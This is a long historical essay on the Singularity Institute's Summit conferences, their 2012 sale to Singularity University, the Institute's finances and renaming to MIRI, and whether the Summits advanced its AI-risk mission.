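In the same January 2013 newsletter, MIRI thanked Vassar for his work as president and said that he had "managed to nearly double" its budget from 2009 to 2011. He ran the Summits in those years, but that alone does not show that they caused the increase.

The newsletter's description of the budget as "nearly double" is fair if it meant what the Institute spent, but not if it meant income. Willey told GiveWell that the Institute had received $631,794 in 2009, and its income in 2011 was $946,356, an increase of 50%. Reinhart noted that the theft seemed to have used up the surplus for 2009, which suggests that ordinary spending that year was about $513,000. In 2011 the Institute spent $955,744, or 86% more.

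Some of that growth came from the Summit itself. If a conference takes in an extra $100,000 and spends it on a bigger hall and more speakers, the charity's budget grows by $100,000 but its researchers get none of the money. Programme income rose by $123,243 between 2010 and 2011 while gifts fell by $91,791, so the small increase in the Institute's income came entirely from its programmes.

| Year | Gifts | Programme income |
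|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 |

Too much else changed for the dates to show what caused the growth. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, the month Vassar announced that he was president. The fellowship programme also began in 2009, the Harry Potter story began in 2010, and Tallinn and Evans made their matching offer at the end of that year. Any of these could have brought in donors. Thiel alone had given $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, and a charity that depends so heavily on one donor can grow or shrink by a third if he changes how much he gives.

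The same caution applies to the figures that seem to count against the Summit. Gifts rose by 32% in 2013, the first year without a Summit, so losing the conference did no obvious harm to fundraising. But some of those gifts could have come from people who had discovered the Institute at earlier Summits, and MIRI now had a donor database and staff who no longer had to run a conference every autumn.

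## Why was the Summit sold in 2012, and on what terms?

According to MIRI's own January 2013 newsletter, Singularity University approached the Institute in late 2011 about acquiring the Summit, and the deal closed about a year later. Vassar was leaving at about that time and Muehlhauser was taking over.

The Institute had already begun to rank the conference below other work. Its strategic plan of August 2011 put public-facing research first, outreach and fundraising second, a better-run organisation third, and the annual Summit last. The plan shows that the Institute's interest in research predated the offer, but not that the Institute wanted to get rid of the Summit, which was still included in the plan.

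The October 2012 Summit went ahead in the meantime, and Muehlhauser later called it the most professional one yet. On 6 December, less than eight weeks after it closed, Singularity University announced its purchase of the Summit.

### What changed hands

According to Singularity University's press release, the university acquired the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute received money and had to find a new name. It would also "remain as co-producers of the Singularity Summit in some succeeding years", but that promise didn't specify which years or how many, or whether the Institute would have any say over the speakers.

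The Institute kept its staff and its mission, and it continued to host the recordings and transcripts of all seven Summits. It gave up its web address, singularity.org. The fundraising appeal that MIRI published to go with the sale lists a redesign of that site among the achievements of 2012 and a new website among the plans for the coming months.

Muehlhauser credited Vassar with building up the Summit until somebody wanted to buy it, and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". In an exit, a start-up's founders sell their company and collect the money. The comparison is fair financially, but founders can usually leave after a sale, while the Institute had to keep operating without the name and best-known activity it had sold.

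### The price

Neither side announced a price. Muehlhauser described the amount only as "a sizable chunk of funding". The best clue is in the Institute's tax returns, which ProPublica's summaries show as reporting zero from sales of assets in 2010 and 2011.

| Year | Sales of assets | Surplus or deficit | The same without asset sales | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $0 | −$9,388 | −$9,388 | $430,443 |
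| 2012 | $332,324 | $319,847 | −$12,477 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $365,806 | $1,020,290 | $654,484 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | −$129,329 | $180,058 | $309,387 | $2,186,119 |

The line records gains and losses, calculated as the sale price minus the asset's value in the charity's books, so it can be negative. A conference that a charity built itself normally has no book value, so the gain from selling it should roughly equal the price.

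The safer guess is that the Summit sold for about $332,000, which assumes that the 2012 figure is from this sale and that the university paid all at once. The deal closed in December, so the university could also have paid in two instalments, one in 2012 and one in 2013, for a total of up to $698,000. But the summaries don't name the buyer or the asset, and the 2013 gain may have come from something else, such as investments or donated property. MIRI evidently had other assets to sell by 2014, because it sold some at a loss.

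Even the lower figure was a lot of money for the Institute, which would have finished 2012 with a small deficit without it. It was also far more than the Summit had been earning. If the conference made a surplus of $20,000 a year, an invented and probably generous figure, the Institute would have needed nearly 17 more Summits to make $332,000. The sale also freed the staff from organising it. The Institute gave up a yearly audience of several hundred people, some of whom might have become donors, but it had never been able to work out how much that audience was worth.

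### Why the university wanted it

Singularity University ran courses on fast-moving technologies for students and business leaders at NASA Research Park, south of San Francisco. Since 2009 it had hosted people from more than 70 countries, and its corporate partners included Google, Nokia and Genentech. Rob Nail, its chief executive, said the Summit would enrich the university's teaching material and expand its global network.

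The university planned a bigger Summit, organised around the subjects it already taught:

- AI and robotics
- energy and environmental systems
- biotechnology and bioinformatics
- medicine and neuroscience
- networks and computing
- nanotechnology
- entrepreneurship
- design

AI would therefore be part of one subject out of eight, and none of the eight was about danger. The Summit's programme had been moving away from AI risk for years under the Institute, and the new owner's plan would have made that shift permanent.

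The university was also acquiring other things with "singularity" in the name. A few weeks earlier it had bought Singularity Hub, a news website about the same technologies. After December it owned a school, a news site, a conference and the most obvious web address, and the only other well-known organisation with the word in its name had agreed to stop using it. Muehlhauser wrote that the deal gave the university "a key asset in the singularity brand space", which is probably what it was paying for.

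The purchase also suited the university because it was turning from a non-profit into a benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but commits itself to a public purpose. Such a company has more use for a brand and a paying audience than a research charity does. The buyer and the seller also knew each other well, because Kurzweil had helped to found both the Summit and the university.

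### Why the Institute sold

The Singularity Institute most often explained the sale as a way to focus on research. In its December newsletter, Muehlhauser called the change the biggest in the Institute's operations since the first Summit. For 12 years it had mostly built a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and he thought it now had enough supporters to move on to research. The Center for Applied Rationality had already taken over rationality training, so selling the Summit would leave the Institute with what it later called "a singular focus on research".

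The Institute also needed the money. Muehlhauser described the proceeds as "much-needed" in January, and said in the press release that they would help pay for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. This reason is hard to separate from the Institute's turn to research, since it could hardly make that change without paying researchers.

A second reason was that people kept confusing the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. The evidence comes from a LessWrong discussion, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*. When one reader asked who had mixed them up, someone who had evidently spoken for the Institute answered that it happened almost every time with people who didn't know either organisation well, "including almost every press person". Another participant had told a man that Singularity University had bought the Summit from the Institute. The man wrote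 back to offer him a product, apparently thinking that he had bought the Summit himself. Others said that when they mentioned the Singularity Institute, people immediately thought of Kurzweil.

These are anecdotes, and most come from people who were pleased with the change. One reader had seen the two organisations confused online only once, in a British newspaper. But they had similar names, worked in the same region and featured Kurzweil as a speaker, so outsiders very likely did confuse them.

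Muehlhauser's third reason, given in the press release, was that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. He was right, and the Institute had helped to broaden it by spending seven years inviting people who used the word in different ways to speak at the Summit. Each Summit made "singularity" a less precise name for an organisation worried about self-improving AI. One LessWrong reader thought the word had "pretty much lost its meaning", and another said it sounded like pseudoscience.

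The Institute had agreed to change its name as a condition of the sale. That is enough to explain the new name, though some readers suspected that the real motive was embarrassment. The Institute doesn't seem to have regretted losing the old name.

### Choosing a new name, and when it took effect

MIRI (2013) announced the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, after "much discussion and market research". It expected complaints that the name gave little idea of what the organisation did, but argued that this was an advantage. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's work can change while its name stays the same. The announcement gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of names that reveal hardly anything.

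The old full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was also a problem because it still sounded as if the Institute favoured AI. It dated from when Yudkowsky wanted to speed AI up. One LessWrong reader joked about a version of the name that would let the Institute be "for or against" AI, depending on which looked wiser that day. Another remarked that the same people were still doing the same things.

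The new name had associations too. "Miri" is the title of a *Star Trek* episode in which a disease has killed all the adults on a planet, and the surviving children must be persuaded that it will kill them too. The reader who pointed this out thought it was a perfect symbol, and somebody from the Institute replied that they hadn't known the plot.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, although MIRI's finance page says it was the Singularity Institute "until February 2013". The January announcement was already in the present tense: "We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The dates differ because the website moved later. According to the announcement, MIRI would stay at singularity.org for a little longer and move to intelligence.org some time before 5 March. It opened the new site on 28 February with a post called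 *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013). Its old email addresses had stopped working by 7 March, when it published its *March Newsletter* (2013).

Older pages on MIRI's site misleadingly suggest that the name changed earlier than it did. The opening of the September 2012 newsletter describes August as a busy month for the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", four months before that name was public. The December fundraising appeal also uses the new name, even though it includes an announcement that the name will change and still has "SI" in two places. Somebody must have replaced the old name in these posts later and missed those two instances.

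### The fund for Friendly AI researchers

Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and the Institute said repeatedly that this money would not pay for its daily operations. It had a practical reason to stress this, because its winter fundraiser began on 6 December, the day the sale was announced, and donors might have wondered why an organisation that had just sold a conference needed their help. Eight donors had put up $115,000 to match other gifts. The Institute moved the deadline from 5 to 20 January and reached its target, raising a total of $230,000.

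The team didn't exist yet, but the Institute had tried out the idea in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week on one problem at its Berkeley office. The Institute mostly wanted to learn how large a team should be and whether the problem could be solved. The four thought their results were worth one to three papers.

The problem came from logic. "This sentence is false" can't be true and can't be false, and in the 1930s Alfred Tarski used a version of this paradox to show that a consistent, reasonably expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The workshop replaced true and false with probabilities. For example, a sentence might read, "The system gives this sentence a probability below one half." If the system gives it 0.3, the sentence is true and should have been given 1, and if the system gives it 0.8,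 the sentence is false and should have been given 0. The system can avoid this contradiction if it gives the sentence exactly one half but has only approximate information about its own probabilities. It can then assign probability 1 to the claim that the number lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not to the claim that it is exactly 0.5.

This bears on self-improving AI, because a machine that rewrites itself needs some reason to trust the reasoning of its next version. By Löb's theorem, an ordinary logical system that proves "if I can prove this statement, it is true" can already prove the statement. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. According to the March newsletter, a similar use of probabilities might get round the theorem, but nobody had yet tried it. MIRI planned a second workshop for April, lasting three weeks, and hoped to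 hold more in the summer and autumn.

The fund could not have supported a team for long. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $103,120 in 2014. At about $100,000 a person, the $332,000 in proceeds would have paid three researchers for a little over a year, and only "most" of that money went into the fund.

It is unclear when MIRI spent the fund after that, or on whom, because ProPublica's summaries give only one total for everything MIRI owned. But MIRI was in no hurry to spend it. Its overall spending fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, partly because it no longer had a conference to pay for, and its listed pay for executives and other staff fell by 30%. It ended 2013 with $1,778,189, enough for about two and a half years at that rate of spending.

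These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the fundraising appeal that many qualified researchers were available "if we can afford to hire them". A year later MIRI could afford several. Some of the gifts may have arrived too late in 2013 to be spent that year, and pay for contractors may appear elsewhere in the return, but MIRI probably had more trouble finding suitable mathematicians than paying them. In 2014 it hired two full-time researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The fund most likely became part of the research budget, because by then MIRI did little besides research and had little reason to keep the money separate.

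### The conference without the Institute

The Institute soon lost the people who knew how to run a Summit. Willey had married and moved to Michigan, and did not work for MIRI in 2013. Anissimov, who had also worked hard on the conference, left in January. The March newsletter attributed his departure to the sale and to "major changes" in how MIRI dealt with the public. Vassar stayed on the board but was busy with his company, MetaMed, which offered patients personalized research into their illnesses.

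This made the promised co-production unlikely, and the accounts suggest that it came to little or nothing. MIRI's programme income fell to almost nothing after the sale and was never much above $30,000 a year over the next decade. So MIRI clearly didn't share in the takings of a large conference, though it could have helped with one for free. MIRI's archive of Summit talks also stops at 2012.

The university did not continue the annual Summit in its old form. It held a European summit in Budapest in November 2013 and another in Amsterdam the next year, and local partners later organised versions in countries including New Zealand, Canada and South Africa. It also ran conferences for particular industries, such as Exponential Medicine and Exponential Finance, and in the second half of the decade a Global Summit in San Francisco. The titles of the industry conferences indicate that they were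 for people such as hospital managers and bankers who wanted to know what technology would do to their business, a different subject from the survival of humanity. Neil Jacobstein, who led the university's teaching on AI and robotics, still sometimes spoke about how to control advanced AI systems.

In February 2018 the university raised $32 million from investors including Boeing. The same month *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported allegations of misconduct by people who had worked there, and also reported that Google had stopped its yearly grants. Nail left in 2019, and the university cut many jobs that year. The pandemic then interrupted its business of bringing executives together in person.

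## Did the Summits serve the Institute's AI risk mission?

The Summits made the Institute better known and helped interest a few important academics in AI risk. But the Institute seems to have found more of its researchers, staff and donors through Yudkowsky's writing and the communities that Vassar built in New York and California.

### From a conference to research

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave three reasons for holding the Summit: it spread the core message, raised funds and "sometimes" brought in top researchers. This implies a chain of four steps:

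1. The Summit attracts an audience and press coverage.
2. Its famous speakers make the Institute more credible.
3. Some of the people who hear about the Institute this way give money or come to work on AI risk.
4. The new researchers help to solve the problem of Friendly AI.

In February of that year, the staff had told GiveWell about their outreach. In Karnofsky's notes they call it "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested in the Institute's work and preparing for a team to build Friendly AI. But when he asked them to list everything they were doing, they left out the Summit and mentioned it only when they discussed money. The next Summit was eight months away, so they may not have been working on it yet.

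### What thousands of people heard

There is good evidence that the Summits publicized the Institute's mission. MIRI (2013) wrote in its strategy for that year that public outreach, particularly the Summit, had brought its mission to thousands of people. "Thousands" is fair, since the seven Summits filled perhaps 6,000 seats, though some people attended every year.

It is less clear whether these people heard about the mission. Only about a tenth of the talks concerned AI risk, and someone who attended both days in 2010 could have concluded that the Institute was a longevity charity. Most of the main press reports after 2008 led with Kurzweil or immortality. When Thiel asked the 2009 audience about their worries, about one in ten chose killer robots.

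Muehlhauser came to think that direct appeals attracted the wrong audience. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he recalled that Yudkowsky's early, direct arguments for the importance of controlling superintelligence had attracted people with an "interest in future technology" instead of people who were good at reasoning. When Yudkowsky explained a basic argument to them, they tended to reply with whatever it reminded them of. A conference with "Singularity" in its name would have attracted much the same people, though Muehlhauser wasn't writing about the Summit.

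He blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. Salamon's 2009 case that AI could kill everyone has several such steps, and a speaker can't easily defend them all in half an hour to someone who came to hear about self-driving cars.

Muehlhauser had a little evidence from talks on AI risk that MIRI gave in 2013 to audiences of 15 to 50 people. The talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, led to some donations. That audience already knew many of the ideas. He had no specific evidence that the talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller companies had achieved anything beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. He admitted that it was early to expect any, and six small audiences are too few to prove much.

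The same review contains the best argument for a broad programme. MIRI held two events of its own in 2013, a relaunch under the new name in April and a party in September for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about AI risk. About 65 people came to the first and 75 to the second, most of them close friends of MIRI. The staff invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major story. The 2007 Summit had attracted more than 40 media outlets. Hardly anybody came to hear about AI risk alone, so the Institute had to offer other subjects to draw a large audience, though it could still have given AI risk more than one talk in a programme of 20.

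### Famous names and few endorsements

Karnofsky was the kind of outsider the Summit might have won over. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the Institute was a good place to donate, but he was open to changing his mind. He planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged his readers to consider going too.

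The following February he told the staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with the Institute, for example by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed it. The staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn did, and that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco area for someone with a good answer to the Institute's arguments and had found nobody.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at Summits, he thought they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, which fit poorly with the belief that AI would be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from openness and strong institutions, with no special theory of Friendly AI. Karnofsky suspected they might support the Institute because of the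 Summit itself, or because they wanted more interest in ambitious technology.

He was right about their talks. Their presence on stage may have impressed casual listeners, but a potential donor who listened closely came away less impressed. Muehlhauser read the critique before publication and largely accepted it. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had not clearly explained. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he added that the Institute was making comprehensive changes.

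Tallinn's endorsement came from reading Yudkowsky, but in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) he also called the Summit a valuable place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas. The best testimonial he offered from an AI developer came from a different event, a conference in Oxford. Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer, had said there that people in his field should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

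Having more supporters did not always help either. Karnofsky (2016) remembered that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, which the staff had told him in 2011 they rejected. If some of those supporters had come through the Summit, they had learned from the Institute that AI mattered but not why the Institute thought so.

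Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. By then he had been reading and arguing about the subject for years, so the Summit contributed little to the change.

MIRI found that mathematics was a quicker way to get academics' attention. In 2013 it posted a draft of its new result on logic and probability, and within hours Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented. They could check the result without an opinion on the singularity. MIRI expected further workshops on such problems to cost only about $5,000 each.

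### Chalmers, Marcus and Tegmark

In a January 2013 tribute, Muehlhauser credited Vassar with building relationships with three leading academics. Chalmers had written two papers that introduced the singularity to mainstream philosophers, the psychologist Gary Marcus was writing about AI safety for the general public, and Tegmark was including a section on the singularity in his next book. All three had spoken at Summits that Vassar ran, Chalmers and Marcus in 2009 and Tegmark in 2011. Vassar may have known them before he invited them, or met them through the invitations, so his work is difficult to separate from the conference's.

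The evidence that the Summits led to research is strongest for Chalmers. In a note to his 2010 paper, he wrote that he had been interested in its ideas since he was a student, but that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit had spurred him to think further about them. The paper mattered enough that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published a series of replies to it.

Tegmark may have been even more useful to the cause, but the link to the Summits is weaker. His 2011 talk was called "The Future of Life", and in 2014 he and Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, which gave out about $7 million for AI safety research in 2015, most of it from Elon Musk. Tallinn also spoke at the 2011 Summit, but the two could have started working together without it, since both already had a strong interest in the long-term future.

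The 2011 strategic plan listed Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to do important work relevant to the mission. Omohundro was already trying to build self-improving machines when he spoke in 2007, so the Summit did more to give him an audience than to interest him in the subject. Miller spoke in 2008 and published *Singularity Rising*, a book for general readers, in 2012.

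### Where the staff came from

According to the same tribute, Vassar's most significant contribution, more than the Summit, might be that he turned a set of Internet discussions into a movement of people who met in person. He began building a community in New York in 2006 and 2007. Three of its early members, Carl Shulman, Amy Willey and Jasen Murray, joined the Institute's staff, and others became major supporters. The first New York Summit was in October 2009, so it can't have started this group.

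Vassar then moved to California, where he, Salamon and Shulman launched the Visiting Fellows programme. According to MIRI, this created the local community, which produced more staff and supporters. Fellows came for months at a time, so the Institute could learn much more about how good they were than it could at a weekend conference.

The Summits did help some of these people find each other. Zack Davis, who later wrote a lot about the rationalist community, first met Vassar in 2008 at a meet-up for readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. The meet-up followed the San Jose Summit, which Davis had not attended (Davis (2025), in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*). Such meetings could easily have been more useful to the Institute than the talks, but nobody kept a record of them.

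None of the four people at MIRI's first mathematics workshop in November 2012 is known to have come to the Institute through a Summit. Yudkowsky had founded the Institute, and Marcello Herreshoff had worked with it occasionally since 2007. Mihály Bárász worked at Google and donated to the Institute. Paul Christiano was already writing about these problems online.

Bill Hibbard had criticised both the 2006 Summit and Yudkowsky over regulation. In 2012 the Singularity Institute nevertheless gave him a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI, and then made him a research associate. Although the conference didn't drive him away, it didn't recruit him, because he had been arguing about the subject well before the first Summit.

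### "Mission accomplished well enough"

The Institute judged its movement-building a success. In the newsletter that announced the sale, Muehlhauser wrote that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because the Institute now had enough supporters to draw researchers from.

That verdict covered LessWrong and the rationality training as well as the Summit, and he had reason to be positive because he was asking for donations in the same newsletter. Four months later, MIRI wrote that it might not hire any new mathematicians in 2013. Money was somewhat limited, but the main reason was that MIRI first wanted to use small, cheap workshops to learn how to produce this research efficiently.

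Muehlhauser (2012) had been less positive five months earlier in *Revisiting SI's 2011 Strategic Plan*, where he reviewed the plan goal by goal and found the Institute "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be". He marked the Summit goals as met or on track, because the 2011 event had taken place with corporate sponsors and the next one promised to be more professional. The staff had also tried to hold a Summit in Europe but couldn't quite finance it. His review covers whether the Summit happened and how well it ran, but not how many people started working on AI risk because of it, which was the purpose of holding it.

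Karnofsky had criticised this habit more generally. He wrote that the Institute lacked "feedback loops", or ways to tell whether its work was succeeding, and that its published goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague. He also thought it preferred people naturally drawn to its views over critics. The Summit was a partial exception to this preference because sceptics spoke there, but they mostly argued with Kurzweil.

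The Institute still valued the conference. MIRI wrote in its 2013 review that it would have continued to run the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it. The sale therefore shows only that the staff preferred the money and the free time to another Summit.

### Did it take time from research?

When *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) appeared, a LessWrong reader asked in the comments why the Institute wasn't also handing the Summit to another organisation, as it was doing with rationality training so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. The Institute handed over the Summit sixteen months later. In the meantime, Muehlhauser wrote that supporters were anxious to see a shift from movement-building to research, and that he had been "fighting for" one since he took over.

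Karnofsky thought the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI, and that these activities did not reach the people most likely to be crucial for building AGI. But his examples were LessWrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books, not the Summit. The Summit did reach a few of those people, including Legg, Hassabis and Norvig.

The conference probably took little of the researchers' time, because Willey and Vassar did most of the organising. According to Muehlhauser, the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012, when it also held a Summit, than in all earlier years combined. He said the Institute was behind schedule largely because it had put so much effort into launching the Center for Applied Rationality. The Summit more likely held back research by taking up management time, which was limited at a charity with seven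 staff.

One donor who commented on his review didn't accept that research and movement-building were in competition. He thought movement-building was very important at that stage because the Institute still needed to find researchers and pay them. That is a good argument for outreach in general, but it supports the Summit only if the Summit found researchers.

### The company of Kurzweil

Davis has argued that Kurzweil's presentation of the singularity put educated people off. In August 2025 he wrote to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was working on a book about the rationalists and had compared their beliefs to a religion. Davis asked why Metz was writing about Yudkowsky's influence and not Kurzweil's, and offered his own answer. He wrote that promises of immortality and superintelligence sound religious to most people, while Yudkowsky's essays on probability and evidence made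 sense to people in Silicon Valley who already thought scientifically. He suspected this was why Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write about reasoning before he could persuade anyone about AI.

If Davis is right, Kurzweil's yearly appearances at the Summit left an impression that the Institute then had to overcome. But it is hard to show that the Institute lost academic support because of its association with him. Chalmers, Tegmark and Norvig all accepted invitations, even though Kurzweil was widely known to have helped found the conference. MIRI's 2013 strategy explained its trouble with academics by factors that would have existed without Kurzweil. It said that research on AI risk often gets little academic attention because it crosses several fields, has to be speculative and depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share.

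MIRI thought prestige mattered. It cut back on outreach in 2013 partly because centres at Oxford and Cambridge were now doing it with the help of their universities' prestige, which MIRI could not match. Its other reason was that more outreach might not add much.

Vassar told Metz in October 2025 that Kurzweil's forecasts had sounded completely implausible and then turned out to be right, whereas Yudkowsky had become better known without a similar record. That is too generous to Kurzweil, since several of the forecasts he made at the Summits failed, but the association with him probably looks less embarrassing now than it did in 2012.

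### Did it encourage people to build AGI?

The most serious charge is that publicity about powerful AI made people want to build it. Sam Altman made a similar claim in 2023, although he meant it as praise. He wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel.

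In a 2011 interview, the Institute told Karnofsky that it was wary of publishing anything useful for building AGI, because that could "work directly against our mission". It was less cautious about people working on AGI. Goertzel, Voss, Hassabis and Legg all spoke about AGI at Summits in front of investors, and in the interview the staff cited the hiring of a friend of their community by Google's AGI team as a sign of outside approval.

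The most important result of the Summits was the 2010 meeting between Hassabis and Thiel. Google bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014, and Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI the next year partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. According to Big Think, Yudkowsky has said that the day OpenAI launched was when he realised humanity probably wouldn't survive. By his standards, then, the meeting may have done harm.

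However, this requires four things to be true. Hassabis would have had to fail to reach Thiel any other way and fail to find another investor. Google would have had to remain without a similar laboratory, and nobody could have founded something like OpenAI for other reasons. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before, an invented but not unreasonable figure, the chance of all four is about 6%. Hassabis had planned his approach for a year and would surely have tried something else. It also isn't obvious that the world would be safer without DeepMind, since Legg was worried about AI risk before he helped found it, and other companies might have cared less.

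### What if there had been no Summits?

The best available comparison is with the Institute's writing online. The *2011 Survey Results* from LessWrong show how about 1,090 readers had first found the site:

| Route to LessWrong | Readers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed | 302 | 27.7% |
| Other blogs | 259 | 23.8% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 196 | 18.0% |
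| A friend | 121 | 11.1% |

These four routes account for about four-fifths of the readers. Even if everyone else had come from a Summit, which is very unlikely, the conference would have brought in only slightly more people than a fan fiction story then less than two years old. By the following year, the story's share had risen to 22%. Some of the friends in the table could have met at a Summit, and people who answer a website's survey are more likely than others to have arrived from another website. But how people joined this community matters, because the strategic plan called it "a critical source of funding and talent".

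Whenever Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he asked how they had become involved and traced it back to their first contact. By the end of 2013, the most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences. The last Summit had been a year earlier, so there would have been fewer recent attendees than before. Still, someone who attended in 2011 could well have made a first donation in 2013, and he doesn't mention any such case.

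The writing also helped the Summit. Ethan Dickinson, the volunteer who transcribed videos of the 2012 talks, had become interested in rationality through the Harry Potter story.

MIRI could measure the story's effect. It gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening, which stopped in the middle of chapter 17, so readers who wanted to continue had to go to that chapter online. Chapter 17 had far more visitors than the chapters around it, and Muehlhauser estimated that between 100 and 400 people a month were arriving from the paperback. The Institute could have asked Summit ticket buyers how they had heard of it and then checked how many later donated, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

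The first year without a Summit went reasonably well. MIRI's new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month, almost twice as many as the old one, though its newsletter list grew by only about 10%, from 9,152 to 10,024. If the Summits had never been held, the Institute would probably have had less press coverage and a weaker connection to Chalmers, but it would still have had LessWrong, the essays, Tallinn and most of its staff.

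### Back to the public

MIRI spent most of the next ten years on technical research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that since 2023 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to control smarter-than-human AI in time, so it wanted governments to agree to stop developing such AI. It had also found the public more willing to listen than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME*'s most-read page for a week, and the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

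Bourgon described the period from about 2006 to 2012 as an attempt to establish communities and fields of study concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. He gave the rationality community as an example and didn't name the Summit. He also wrote that MIRI's past outreach had been to technical audiences who might do relevant research. That description fits the mathematics workshops well but fits the Summit poorly, since anyone could buy a ticket and the speakers included Temple Grandin, James Randi and a panel of venture capitalists.

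The new approach was much narrower than the Summit's. MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy aimed at policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Its one request was to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI promised to be blunt about this, even if some people stopped inviting it to things. It admitted that it was "relatively new to the world of communications and policy" and probably making mistakes. That year its staff went to other people's conferences, including the technology festival SXSW and the hacker convention DEF CON, according to MIRI's review of their work.

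The strategy included a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), someone speaking for MIRI called the book and its publicity "something we'd never tried before". The book was new, but MIRI had sought publicity for years, and few of the people who organised the Summits were still there to remember how that went.

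Vassar, who did remember, saw no change of purpose. When Metz asked him in October 2025 what he had been trying to achieve around the time of the 2008 Summit, he pointed to a copy of the book on the table and said this had been "everybody's goal all the time". He said they wanted people to pay attention to a few short, simple arguments and check whether they held up. The 2008 Summit had no talk on AI risk.
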